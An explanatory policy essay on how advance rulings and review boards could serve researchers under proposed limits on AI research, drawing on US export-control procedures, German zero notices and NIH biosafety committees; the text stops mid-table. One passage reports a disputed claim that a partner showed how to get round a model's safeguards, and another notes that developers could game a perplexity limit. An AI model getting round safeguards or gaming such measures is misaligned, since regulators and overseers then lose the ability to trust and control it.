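# Advance Rulings and Review Boards for Borderline AI Research

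## Why AI researchers might need a ruling before they start

An advance ruling is an official written answer, given before work starts, on whether a described project falls under a restriction. Customs and tax authorities issue them routinely. An importer can learn a product's tariff heading before shipping it, and a company can learn how a merger will be taxed before signing it. Export-control agencies answer a similar question about goods and technical data. Biosafety committees do something related when they approve genetic-engineering experiments before they begin.

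AI researchers have had little use for advance rulings, because hardly any law forbids a particular kind of AI research as such. Some proposals to halt or slow the most advanced AI would change that by restricting research as well as computing power, and many ordinary projects would be close to what they prohibit. No government appears to have set up a ruling system for such projects, so anyone designing one has to draw on institutions built for other purposes and on proposals that discuss the matter only briefly.

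### From a cap on computing power to limits on research

Plans for restraining AI usually start with hardware. The specialised chips are expensive, few firms can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, so inspectors can count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed plan of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that advocates a halt, published it in November 2025. The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

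A cap like this limits computation, which is only one of the two things that make models better. The other is better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

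Either rate of algorithmic progress would weaken a fixed cap. The draft's upper threshold is 100 times its lower one. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in a little over four years at threefold a year, or in under fourteen months at sixtyfold. After that, a training run that needs no approval could produce a model that once required a prohibited run. Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

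Average rates of progress also don't show sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven in one step, which would ordinarily take roughly two years. Another jump of that size might come with little warning, and an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

These historical rates come from years when researchers could test ideas on ever larger clusters, so they may overstate progress under a cap. Slower progress would delay the erosion but not stop it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but still find it necessary. Barnett writes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. A shorter pause could perhaps do without them.

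### The draft agreement's research article

Article VIII of the draft agreement creates a category called restricted research, which covers work that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) or undermine the checks on compliance. This can include work on better general training methods, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

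Restricted research is either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may proceed, but the state where it happens must monitor it and open it to international review. Prohibited research may not proceed, and states must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, so a grant-maker, a head of department or a journal editor could have the same question as the person running the experiment. The line also differs between versions of the proposal. *Article VIII*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book behind the proposal, uses "banned" where the 2025 report uses "prohibited". It also covers all research on kinds of AI beyond machine learning, while the report restricts such research only if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

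Someone would have to decide where a given project falls, and the draft gives that job to a Research Controls division inside the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement from day to day. Each member state sends the division a representative. The division interprets the outer boundary of restricted research and the inner boundary between controlled and prohibited work, and it answers questions about both from researchers, organisations and states. Scher and colleagues evidently expect a steady flow of questions, since they compare the division to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information counts as secret.

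The same division may also redraw both boundaries as conditions change or on request. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sits above it, and the council's members can veto the technical body's decisions, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. A researcher who received a favourable answer in March might therefore find in June that a boundary had moved or that a council member had objected.

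Articles VIII and IX, the two that deal with research, do not specify whether the answer still holds after such a change. They also set no deadline for a reply, prescribe no form for a request, do not state whether a reply binds anyone, and provide no appeal. The article on disputes does set a deadline for states, giving a government five days to respond to an inquiry.

The missing binding effect is probably the most serious of these gaps, because the draft gives interpretation and enforcement to different bodies. The international division interprets the categories, while a domestic agency in each country, under Article IX, explains them to researchers and imposes the penalties. Neither article obliges the domestic agency to spare a researcher who relied on what the division had written. A ruling is binding only if the authority that issued it must honour it towards the applicant until it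 properly withdraws it. Under this draft, the ruling would also have to bind the domestic agency.

The drafters offer their text as an example and leave much of the detail in other areas to annexes that nobody has written, so a ruling procedure could go into one of them. They do recognize the problem of borderline work. Article IX lists "projects difficult to distinguish from restricted research" among the places where American and Chinese auditors might be stationed permanently. But an embedded auditor watches a project that is already running, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to begin.

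Many people could have such questions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. The draft also restricts research on chips, so it would affect part of the hardware industry too. They estimate that the most relevant firms there employ around a million people, though few of those do the critical work. If one in twenty conference attendees asked one question a year, the division would have 3,500 questions to answer annually.

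### Rulings, opinions, licences and approvals

"Getting permission" can mean four different things, and the draft's phrase "respond to questions" could cover at least two of them.

An advance ruling settles whether a restriction applies. When the US Internal Revenue Service issues a private letter ruling on a planned transaction, it commits to applying that ruling to the taxpayer, provided the taxpayer described the facts truthfully and completely.

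An advisory opinion explains how an authority interprets its rule, but it has weaker binding force or none. The same tax agency issues information letters that explain general principles of tax law but do not bind the agency.

A licence permits something that is restricted. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company may need a licence from the Commerce Department before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States.

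A review board approves a particular piece of work after people with relevant knowledge have examined its risks and safeguards. For example, an institutional biosafety committee reads a plan to insert a gene into a virus and decides whether the laboratory's containment is good enough.

Someone who applies for a licence more or less accepts that the restriction covers the project, while someone who asks for a ruling may hope to hear that it does not. A review board can make a project safer by requiring changes before approving it, which a pure classification cannot do. An authority can give an advisory opinion quickly and cheaply because it risks so little by doing so. The draft agreement seems to need a ruling on whether work is restricted, a second on whether restricted work is controlled or prohibited, and some kind of continuing review for controlled work.

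### What an unclear rule costs

A researcher with a lawful project still has reason to fear a vague rule. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, is the standard economic treatment of the question and explains why. If nobody can predict exactly where a court or agency will draw the line, people who keep to the right side of it still face some chance of punishment, and people on the wrong side have some chance of escaping it.

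Those two chances have opposite effects. The hope of escaping punishment weakens deterrence. But extra caution also lowers the odds of punishment, so a cautious person goes well beyond what the law requires. Craswell and Calfee show that either effect can be stronger. People are more likely to be too cautious when the uncertainty is modest and clusters around the actual legal limit. When the rule is so vague that careful conduct hardly improves their odds, they may take too little care.

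In a hypothetical case, a project is worth 100 to its researcher, the penalty for unlawful research is 1,000, and the researcher sees a 15% chance that the authority will judge the project unlawful. The expected value is 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = 100 − 150 = −50, so the researcher drops the project, although it is probably lawful. With these numbers, any risk above 10% would lead the researcher to drop it.

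Suppose a trimmed version, without the most interesting experiment, is worth 70 and carries a 3% risk. Its expected value is 70 − 30 = 40, so the researcher chooses that version instead. This is the excess caution Craswell and Calfee describe, because the researcher drops an experiment that was most likely legal and that no official had forbidden.

If the original project were worth 400 to a company, and the penalty and odds stayed the same, its expected value would be 400 − 150 = 250, and the company would go ahead without asking anyone. The vague rule therefore deters the academic but not the company, for reasons unrelated to the work's danger or legality. Regulators could raise the penalty until the company hesitates too, but that would deter even more people with small, probably harmless projects.

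If a binding ruling is available, the researcher can ask first and drop the project if the answer is no. With an 85% chance of a favourable answer, this option is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85 before counting the effort and delay of asking. If those reduce that value by 20, the researcher is still 65 better off than by giving up. An advisory opinion helps less, because some of the risk remains after it arrives. The project becomes worth doing only if the opinion lowers the researcher's estimate of the risk from 15% to below 10%.

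The case assumes that the authority catches every unlawful project, that the researcher keeps the benefit even when punished, and that only average outcomes matter. Imperfect detection would weaken the deterrent, while fear of prison would strengthen it. Prison is plausible here. The draft agreement leaves penalties to each state but requires them to be a "sufficient deterrent". Scher and colleagues note that penalties may need to be severe and point to the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

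A supporter of a halt might answer that if one wrong experiment could help cause a catastrophe, researchers should stay well within the legal limits. This argument has some merit, and the drafters deliberately set their computing thresholds low. But they also want the research limits to be as narrow as possible, and they promise that application-specific work is "permitted and encouraged". A rule that scares people away from permitted work fails by that standard, and the failure goes unnoticed because nobody keeps a record of the projects that researchers dropped.

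### The debate in late 2026

The draft agreement is not close to adoption. Its drafters write that the political will for it does not yet exist, and MIRI expects governments to reach it, if at all, in stages. The AI companies' proposals have more momentum in late 2026, and these proposals would pace development without banning fields of research.

Discussion in Washington has mostly been about finished models and the firms that build them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. The blueprint came out alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

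On 30 November OpenAI went further. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Researchers with questions about the limits therefore have nobody to ask yet.

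Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks to a limit based on pretraining loss, the quantity that perplexity expresses. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The first drawback is that the measure misses what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. The other two drawbacks are that developers could game the measure and that a cap would push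 them toward reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also takes from the same reply the point that labs held at a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. This is very nearly MIRI's argument about caps on computing power, but it comes from a company that does not want a halt. Kaplan proposes measuring more things, including how much AI is speeding up AI research, while MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also considers a perplexity limit worth having but easy to game and weaker than other pacing proposals.

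The proposal that comes closest to regulating research appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlines US legislation that includes "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He rejects a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait in the meantime.

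A waiting period before a new model can be used to improve its successor produces the same kind of borderline cases as a list of forbidden topics, though it sounds much simpler. If an engineer asks a nine-day-old model to fix a bug in a data-cleaning script, it is unclear whether that counts as improving the successor. The same may be true when a safety team has the model write tests for the next one. Somebody would have to tell the engineer and the safety team whether the rule covers their work.

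## How export-control agencies rule on what an item is

Before sending a product, design or piece of software abroad, an American company has to know which export rules apply, and for decades it has been able to ask officials. Two departments keep separate lists. The State Department's US Munitions List covers weapons and related services and data. The Commerce Department's Commerce Control List covers dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Items on the State list need a licence for almost every destination, while many on the Commerce list need none for most countries, so a good deal of money can depend on which list covers an item.

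Companies classify their own products and are responsible for any mistakes. A company in doubt can ask the State Department whether the munitions list covers an item, or ask the Commerce Department which entry on its own list describes it. The two questions sound alike, and companies have got into trouble by asking only Commerce. These procedures are probably the closest existing equivalents to a ruling on a borderline AI project, because in both, officials read a technical description and decide whether a restriction written in general terms applies to it.

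### Asking the State Department

A commodity jurisdiction determination is the State Department's decision on whether an item is on the munitions list. *Commodity jurisdiction* (eCFR), the regulation that governs the procedure, makes it available "if doubt exists", but does not define doubt or require a pending sale. An exporter can also use the procedure to ask State to take an item off the list, though State must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing it.

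The applicant fills in form DS-4076 online and attaches drawings, specifications and brochures. The Department of State estimates in its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) that each request takes four hours of work, and it expects about 300 requests a year. The hypothetical 3,500 questions a year about AI research would be more than ten times as many.

Anyone may file a request, but State generally wants it to come from the original manufacturer or someone the manufacturer has authorised, because the manufacturer knows how the product was developed. Early in 2026, several members of the public objected that this stops them from using the form to report companies they suspect of illegal exports. State replied that they should report suspicions through its tip line. Separating requests for rulings from reports of suspected violations would also make sense for AI research,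 where a rival could otherwise present an accusation about somebody else's project as a question.

State consults the Defense and Commerce departments, and sometimes other agencies or industry, before it decides. eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* lists what they consider: the item's form and fit, its function and performance capability, and other information from the applicant, including the history of its design, development and use. Glynn (2024), in *Commodity Jurisdiction*, training slides for exporters from the law firm Holland & Hart, defines form as the item's shape and materials, and fit as its ability to connect physically with something else. Glynn defines function as what the designers meant the item to do, and performance capability as how well it does that, measured by speed, pressure or accuracy, for example.

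Glynn's example of a fuel pump shows how fine the distinctions can get. A manufacturer adapts a civil aircraft's pump for a military aircraft. If the engineers change only the pump's shape to fit a different space, it still counts as equivalent to the civil pump, but not if they also use stronger materials so that it can pump at higher pressure. The comparison works because a civil pump is already in production.

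Design history covers facts that nobody could learn by inspecting the object. Glynn advises applicants to explain who paid for the initial development, whether the underlying technology began as a military project, and whether the product contains parts first designed for a weapon. A company that claims to have developed a general-purpose product needs documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, to support the claim.

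The State Department can also place an item on the munitions list because it gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage", even if no existing entry describes it. In those cases officials look at what the item does and how other countries control it. An applicant can therefore receive a restriction that nobody could have found by reading the list. This gives a cautious company a reason not to ask for a ruling, and researchers would have the same reason if an AI authority could redraw its own categories.

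In a determination, State may place the item in a named category of the munitions list or find that it belongs under Commerce's rules. An item under Commerce's rules may match an entry on the Commerce list, or it may be "EAR99", the label for items that Commerce regulates but does not list. On one day in October 2010, according to Glynn's extract from State's published decisions, State put several helicopter-blade parts under a Commerce entry, labelled a hydraulic test stand EAR99, and kept waveguides for a Pakistani defence radar plant on the munitions list. State can also return a request without action if the applicant has supplied too little information. Glynn warns applicants to treat the item as a munition until the answer arrives, and reminds them that false statements in a request can be criminal.

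The departments often disagree. Between late 1997 and mid-2001, Commerce and Defense gave State conflicting recommendations in 35% of the cases where both made one. State arbitrates these disputes, but a department that objects to its initial view can appeal to more senior officials there, and ultimately to the President. An applicant who dislikes the result can ask State to reconsider.

According to Glynn, the finished determination is binding but can be reconsidered. If State has found that an item falls under another department's jurisdiction, that finding holds until the munitions list changes or a later determination replaces it. A determination covers only the product that State examined, so another company can rely on it only if it exports exactly the same product.

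### Why the buyer's plans don't settle the question

Under the State Department's regulations, the buyer's intended use of an item after export, whether military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in deciding whether the munitions list covers it.

Under the rule on intended use, an item's classification depends on the designer's purpose at the time of design. The munitions list covers ceramic armour tiles designed specially for the Stryker, a US Army armoured vehicle, but not tiles designed for a commercial armoured car. A later sale changes neither classification, even if a museum buys the Stryker tiles or an army buys the commercial ones.

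The rule is practical because past design work leaves records that officials can check, whereas a buyer can lie about future plans, change them or resell the goods. Commerce does consider end use and end users when it decides on licences, but mostly not when it decides what an item is.

Under a similar rule for AI, a researcher could not easily get a general training method cleared by promising to use it only on medical scans, because officials would look at what the method can do and what the researcher developed it for. This fits the draft agreement reasonably well, because its exemption for research on particular applications does not cover work that advances general capabilities.

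But the analogy has a serious weakness, because State usually rules on a product that exists, with measured performance and a development history. A researcher who asks before starting has only a plan and some guesses about the result. Nobody can measure the performance of an untried training method, and finding out may be the whole purpose of the project. Officials would have to rely on the stated aim of the work, which is much closer to the kind of evidence considered suspect under the intended-use rule.

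### Asking Commerce

A company that is confident its product falls under Commerce's rules can send a classification request to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs Commerce's export controls. The bureau replies with either an export control classification number, the code for an entry on the list, or the EAR99 label. The company can use the number to find out which destinations need a licence.

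The Bureau of Industry and Security's published regulation puts much of the work on the applicant. A request may cover at most six items unless the bureau makes an exception. The applicant must attach precise technical specifications, recommend a classification, and explain the recommendation using the technical limits in the control list entry. An applicant who cannot decide on a recommendation must explain which ambiguities in the list prevented it. This requirement is worth copying because it makes applicants read the rule first and shows officials where the rule is unclear.

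An exporter can ask for an advisory opinion on how the bureau interprets any of its regulations, or on whether a particular sale to a particular customer needs a licence and would be likely to get one. A favourable opinion does not commit the bureau to granting the licence later.

The Commerce Department completed 12,457 classification requests in fiscal years 1998 to 2001, or about 3,100 a year, which is close to the hypothetical load for AI research. This shows that an agency can handle such questions in large numbers, but not whether Commerce handled them well.

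### What auditors found in 2002

The evidence comes mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1996, the National Security Council issued guidance on when Commerce should consult the other departments, after Commerce had classified missile technology that belonged under State's control and the technology had reached China. Commerce was to refer any classification request for an item designed or modified for military use, or derived from such an item. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined how the guidance worked in practice.

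Commerce had referred 40 of the 12,457 requests, about one in 300. The departments agreed that 12 involved items under State's control and nine involved items under Commerce's. Another 18 needed a full commodity jurisdiction review, and the company withdrew the last one. Commerce chose these cases because they looked doubtful, so they don't show how often it erred in the rest.

GAO then found 253 more requests that appeared to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral. Commerce had issued no classification in 212 of these cases, so the total is not a count of wrong rulings. It had returned those requests and told the companies either that the item was under State's jurisdiction or that State should review it. Its failure in those cases was not informing State, and several of the companies never registered with State as the law required. Commerce did classify the items in the other 41 cases,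 and 37 of those cases involved categories that appeared on both departments' lists.

The confirmed misclassifications were fewer. GAO described "several instances", including items for analysing missile flight-test data and products with night-vision technology. It gave no overall error rate and could hardly have calculated one, since Defense officials discovered some of the mistakes only because the companies later applied to Commerce for licences. About two-thirds of Commerce's classifications were for items that generally needed no licence for export to most destinations, so no later application would have exposed an error in those cases.

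Commerce officials told GAO that they had enough experience to recognise a munition and that more referrals would slow everything down. They were already missing their 14-day deadline most of the time. They acknowledged that the referral criteria were subjective and that reviewers had applied them inconsistently. State and Defense officials thought Commerce should refer most requests, if not all. The departments interpreted the same sentence of guidance differently. Defense took "derived from" military technology to cover most of the Commerce list, while Commerce took it to mean recent conversions.

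A dispute between two departments stopped some rulings. After Congress moved control of commercial satellites "and related items" from Commerce to State in 1998, the departments could not agree on which items were related. State put 33 requests on hold, most of them from 1999. In the meantime, four companies told GAO that they were exporting their space items under State's rules, and a fifth said it was using Commerce's rules because Commerce had advised it to. Neither department had told waiting applicants in writing what to do.

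Little changed afterwards. GAO tracks each recommendation by department and counts three of the eleven entries as implemented, all concerning staffing. Commerce finished a round of hiring, and Defense assigned one more person to the work. The departments did not revise the referral criteria or the guidance. GAO had suggested that Commerce ask applicants about an item's origins and uses, which Commerce needed to know to spot a munition, but Commerce declined to revise its instructions. When GAO looked back over its export-control reports from 2001 to 2010, it still named getting agencies to agree on what to control as a likely obstacle to reform.

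The export-control reforms of 2013 introduced some joint review. If a company wants Commerce to confirm that a slightly altered part is not "specially designed" for a controlled product, Commerce, State and Defense must now all agree. This covers a narrow class of requests, but it is the kind of arrangement GAO had been asking for.

These figures are old, and the system has since changed its lists and software, so they are not a reliable guide to today's error rate. They are more useful as evidence about how to design a ruling office. An office that sees only the technical specifications, and loses time whenever it consults a colleague elsewhere, will tend not to consult.

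### The 2010 rule and the risk it left with exporters

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010), Commerce responded to the confusion over jurisdiction by announcing that neither a classification nor an advisory opinion counts as a government determination that an item falls under Commerce's rules. Exporters may not rely on or cite either document as evidence of such a determination.

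State's regulations, unlike Commerce's, provide for determinations of jurisdiction. When Commerce classifies an item, it therefore assumes that it controls the item and decides only which entry describes it. The applicant should already have confirmed that Commerce controls the item, by reading the regulations or asking State. Commerce now prints a reminder on each classification that it applies to the listed items "if they are subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations that Commerce enforces.

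Commerce presented this as a reminder of a long-standing principle and gave that as its reason for skipping the usual advance notice and public comment. The rule also applied to classifications and opinions that Commerce had already issued. Yet exporters had been treating classifications as permission. A senior State official told GAO in 2002 that Commerce's mistakes could make enforcement harder, because companies could say the government had directed them to export through Commerce. The 2010 rule weakened that defence but gave Commerce no new duty to check with State.

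In one case that GAO uncovered, Commerce had given a company's explosives detectors a classification that allowed exports to most countries without a licence. A competitor, which was selling the same devices under State licences and losing time on every order, reported the company to State. State then determined that the devices were on the munitions list.

Suppose the same thing happened to a company today. Its engineers find a Commerce entry that fits their detector and file a classification request recommending it, with full specifications attached. They don't mention that the sensor began in an army programme, because the instructions for the request don't require it. Commerce agrees, and the entry requires no licence for the countries in question, so the company ships 40 detectors to foreign airports. A competitor then tips off State, which opens a review, learns about the army programme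 and determines that the detector is a munition.

The company has now made 40 unlicensed exports of a defence article, and it never registered with State as a manufacturer of one. Its Commerce document is genuine and correctly identifies the entry that would apply if Commerce controlled the detector, but the company may not cite it as evidence that Commerce had jurisdiction. The document would not make the shipments lawful, though it might help in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove a wilful violation, and State might reduce a civil penalty because of it.

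To be safe, the company would have had to ask State first and then Commerce. Large exporters with specialist lawyers know this, but a graduate student with a question about a training run probably would not. The draft agreement creates a very similar risk by splitting the work between an international interpreter and a domestic enforcer.

### Germany's zero notice

Germany offers exporters a broader answer. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) can issue a *Nullbescheid*, or zero notice, an official finding that a planned export is neither prohibited nor in need of a licence. The exporter describes the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and BAFA checks the transaction against the control lists and the rules on end use and embargoes. An exporter who only wants to know whether a product is on a list can ask for the simpler *Auskunft zur Güterliste*, a technical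 opinion on the goods.

Under general German administrative law, the zero notice is an administrative act, a formal decision by an authority on an individual case. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, such a decision stays in force until the authority withdraws or revokes it, or until it expires. The notice therefore gives an exporter protection that the American company with the detectors lacked: BAFA cannot simply change its mind about a completed shipment, and other German authorities, including customs, should in principle accept a valid notice.

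The protection covers only the transaction that the exporter described, so the exporter needs to make a new request if the customer or end use changes. An exporter who obtained the notice with false or incomplete information cannot claim to have relied on it in good faith. The Act also lets an authority revoke a lawful decision if leaving it in place would endanger the public interest and either the facts have changed or the law changed before the holder used the decision. The holder may then be able to claim compensation for losses from justified reliance. A German notice does not bind other countries, so an exporter whose goods contain American components may still need permission from the US government.

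It is less clear what happens to an unused notice when the control list changes. The finding concerns the law at the time of issue, and a notice may carry an expiry date or conditions, so a prudent exporter would ask again. This would be common in AI research, because what counts as restricted could change several times during a long project. A German-style ruling would protect the work already done but give weaker assurance about the next experiment.

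BAFA can give this broader answer partly because it asks for more information. The zero notice depends on the recipient and the end use, which the State Department's jurisdiction procedure mostly disregards. A research authority could likewise rule on a whole project, including who runs it, which computers they use and their publication plans. This would make the ruling more useful to that researcher but less useful to anyone else.

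### Why universities have rarely had to ask

Most academic AI researchers have never filed these requests, because American export controls largely exclude their work. A 1985 presidential directive set a policy of leaving the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and using classification where national security requires control. Commerce's regulations define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The regulations do not cover technology and software that arise from such research if the researchers intend to publish them. State has a similar but narrower exclusion, centred on American universities.

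The exclusion depends on the openness of the research and hardly at all on its subject, so a paper on a more efficient way to train large models qualifies as easily as one on bird migration. A university loses the exclusion if it lets a sponsor veto publication, though a sponsor may usually review a manuscript briefly to protect its patents or confidential information. The exclusion also doesn't cover everything a project uses, so a laboratory may still need a licence to ship a controlled instrument abroad or to give a foreign student a sponsor's secret design.

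Companies can also benefit from the exclusion, but only when they publish, and most of the leading developers now keep a good deal secret. Even so, secret training methods have seldom matched a control-list entry that would require a licence. The exclusion has had gaps in the past, notably for encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein's request about his own encryption program led to a long court case.

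Proposals to restrict AI research would remove this exclusion for work intended for publication. Export controls are meant to keep technology from particular foreigners, which serves little purpose once anyone can read the paper. The draft agreement is meant to prevent certain knowledge from being created, and publication would spread it, so Article VIII forbids publishing prohibited research. A university's intent to publish, which exempts its research from export controls, would count against it under the agreement. Thousands of people who have never had to think about classification would need rulings, and their universities' export-control offices have relied for decades on an exclusion that would no longer help.

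### Control by letter in June 2026

Commerce can also impose a control on a single company without any request. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

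The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

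Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a regulation would normally require (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, since the models had not previously been under any export restriction.

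Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but doubted that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the same doubt. It also notes that Commerce's letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. A user of the models sued on 23 June to challenge the theory.

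Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that a second letter, on 26 June, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June, after a review of the national-security concerns, the department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days.

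Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence, but before 12 June it had no way to find out that its models would need one. Commerce had published no criteria for deciding which models were too dangerous for foreign users, or which safeguards would be good enough. Another developer with a similar model could have asked for an advisory opinion, but Commerce had no published standard to interpret, and its answer would not have been binding.

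Two weeks after the letter, another developer, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. A general release followed only after the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another such letter makes the government's "voluntary" framework for advanced models compulsory in practice. The executive order behind the framework expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but the secrecy it objects to is not in dispute. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell in mid-October which models the framework covered.

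The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put the weights of the most advanced AI models on the control list under entry 4E091. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records that Commerce later told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. But in July 2026, Commerce's regulations still let developers ask the department to confirm that the entry did not cover their models. A developer had to show that training its model had taken fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks.

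This is the closest American law has come to an advance ruling on AI. It had a form, a responsible office and a test that applicants could partly apply themselves, although they would have had to estimate how much computation someone else's model needed. The test also loosened automatically, because each stronger published model raised the limit for everyone. Commerce formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule's regulations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It had never enforced them, so the test for AI models was never properly tried.

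## How biosafety committees clear experiments before they begin

Biosafety committees are a closer model for judging a research plan than export-control officials, who usually rule on something that already exists. Since 1976, scientists at institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, have generally needed a local committee's approval before altering the DNA of a laboratory organism. The committee reads a description of the proposed work and decides whether it may go ahead and in what kind of laboratory.

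The committee must classify an experiment before it can judge its safety, because the rules treat some experiments as nearly harmless and require others to go to the head of NIH.

### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University developed a technique for inserting foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. In 1974, a panel led by Berg warned in the journal *Science* that some of the resulting molecules could be hazardous and called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. One fear was that a bacterium engineered to resist antibiotics might escape the lab. The next year, the National Academy of Sciences held a meeting at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to work out how the research could continue safely.

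Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), a journalistic investigation, describes a meeting attended mostly by senior scientists, with a few lawyers and public officials. Some people had wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to attend too. The official summary of the meeting did not contain the word "regulation".

NIH issued its Guidelines in 1976 as conditions of funding, without the force of law. NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder* warned institutions that the agency could suspend or end their funding for recombinant DNA research, or require its prior approval for every such project. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving all oversight of the research to an independent commission, but major scientific organisations rallied against the bill and defeated it.

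Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed binding rules after a heated council hearing about a planned Harvard laboratory. Today, anyone doing recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or Boston must have a biosafety committee, even without NIH funding. In most other places, a company that takes no NIH money can ignore the NIH Guidelines. AI rules that applied only to recipients of government funding would therefore affect university laboratories but largely miss the leading developers, which are funded by investment and sales.

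### Six tiers of experiment

The Guidelines sort experiments into six tiers, which Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* lists in order of strictness.

| Section | What the researcher needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Approval from the NIH Director and the local committee before starting | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control |
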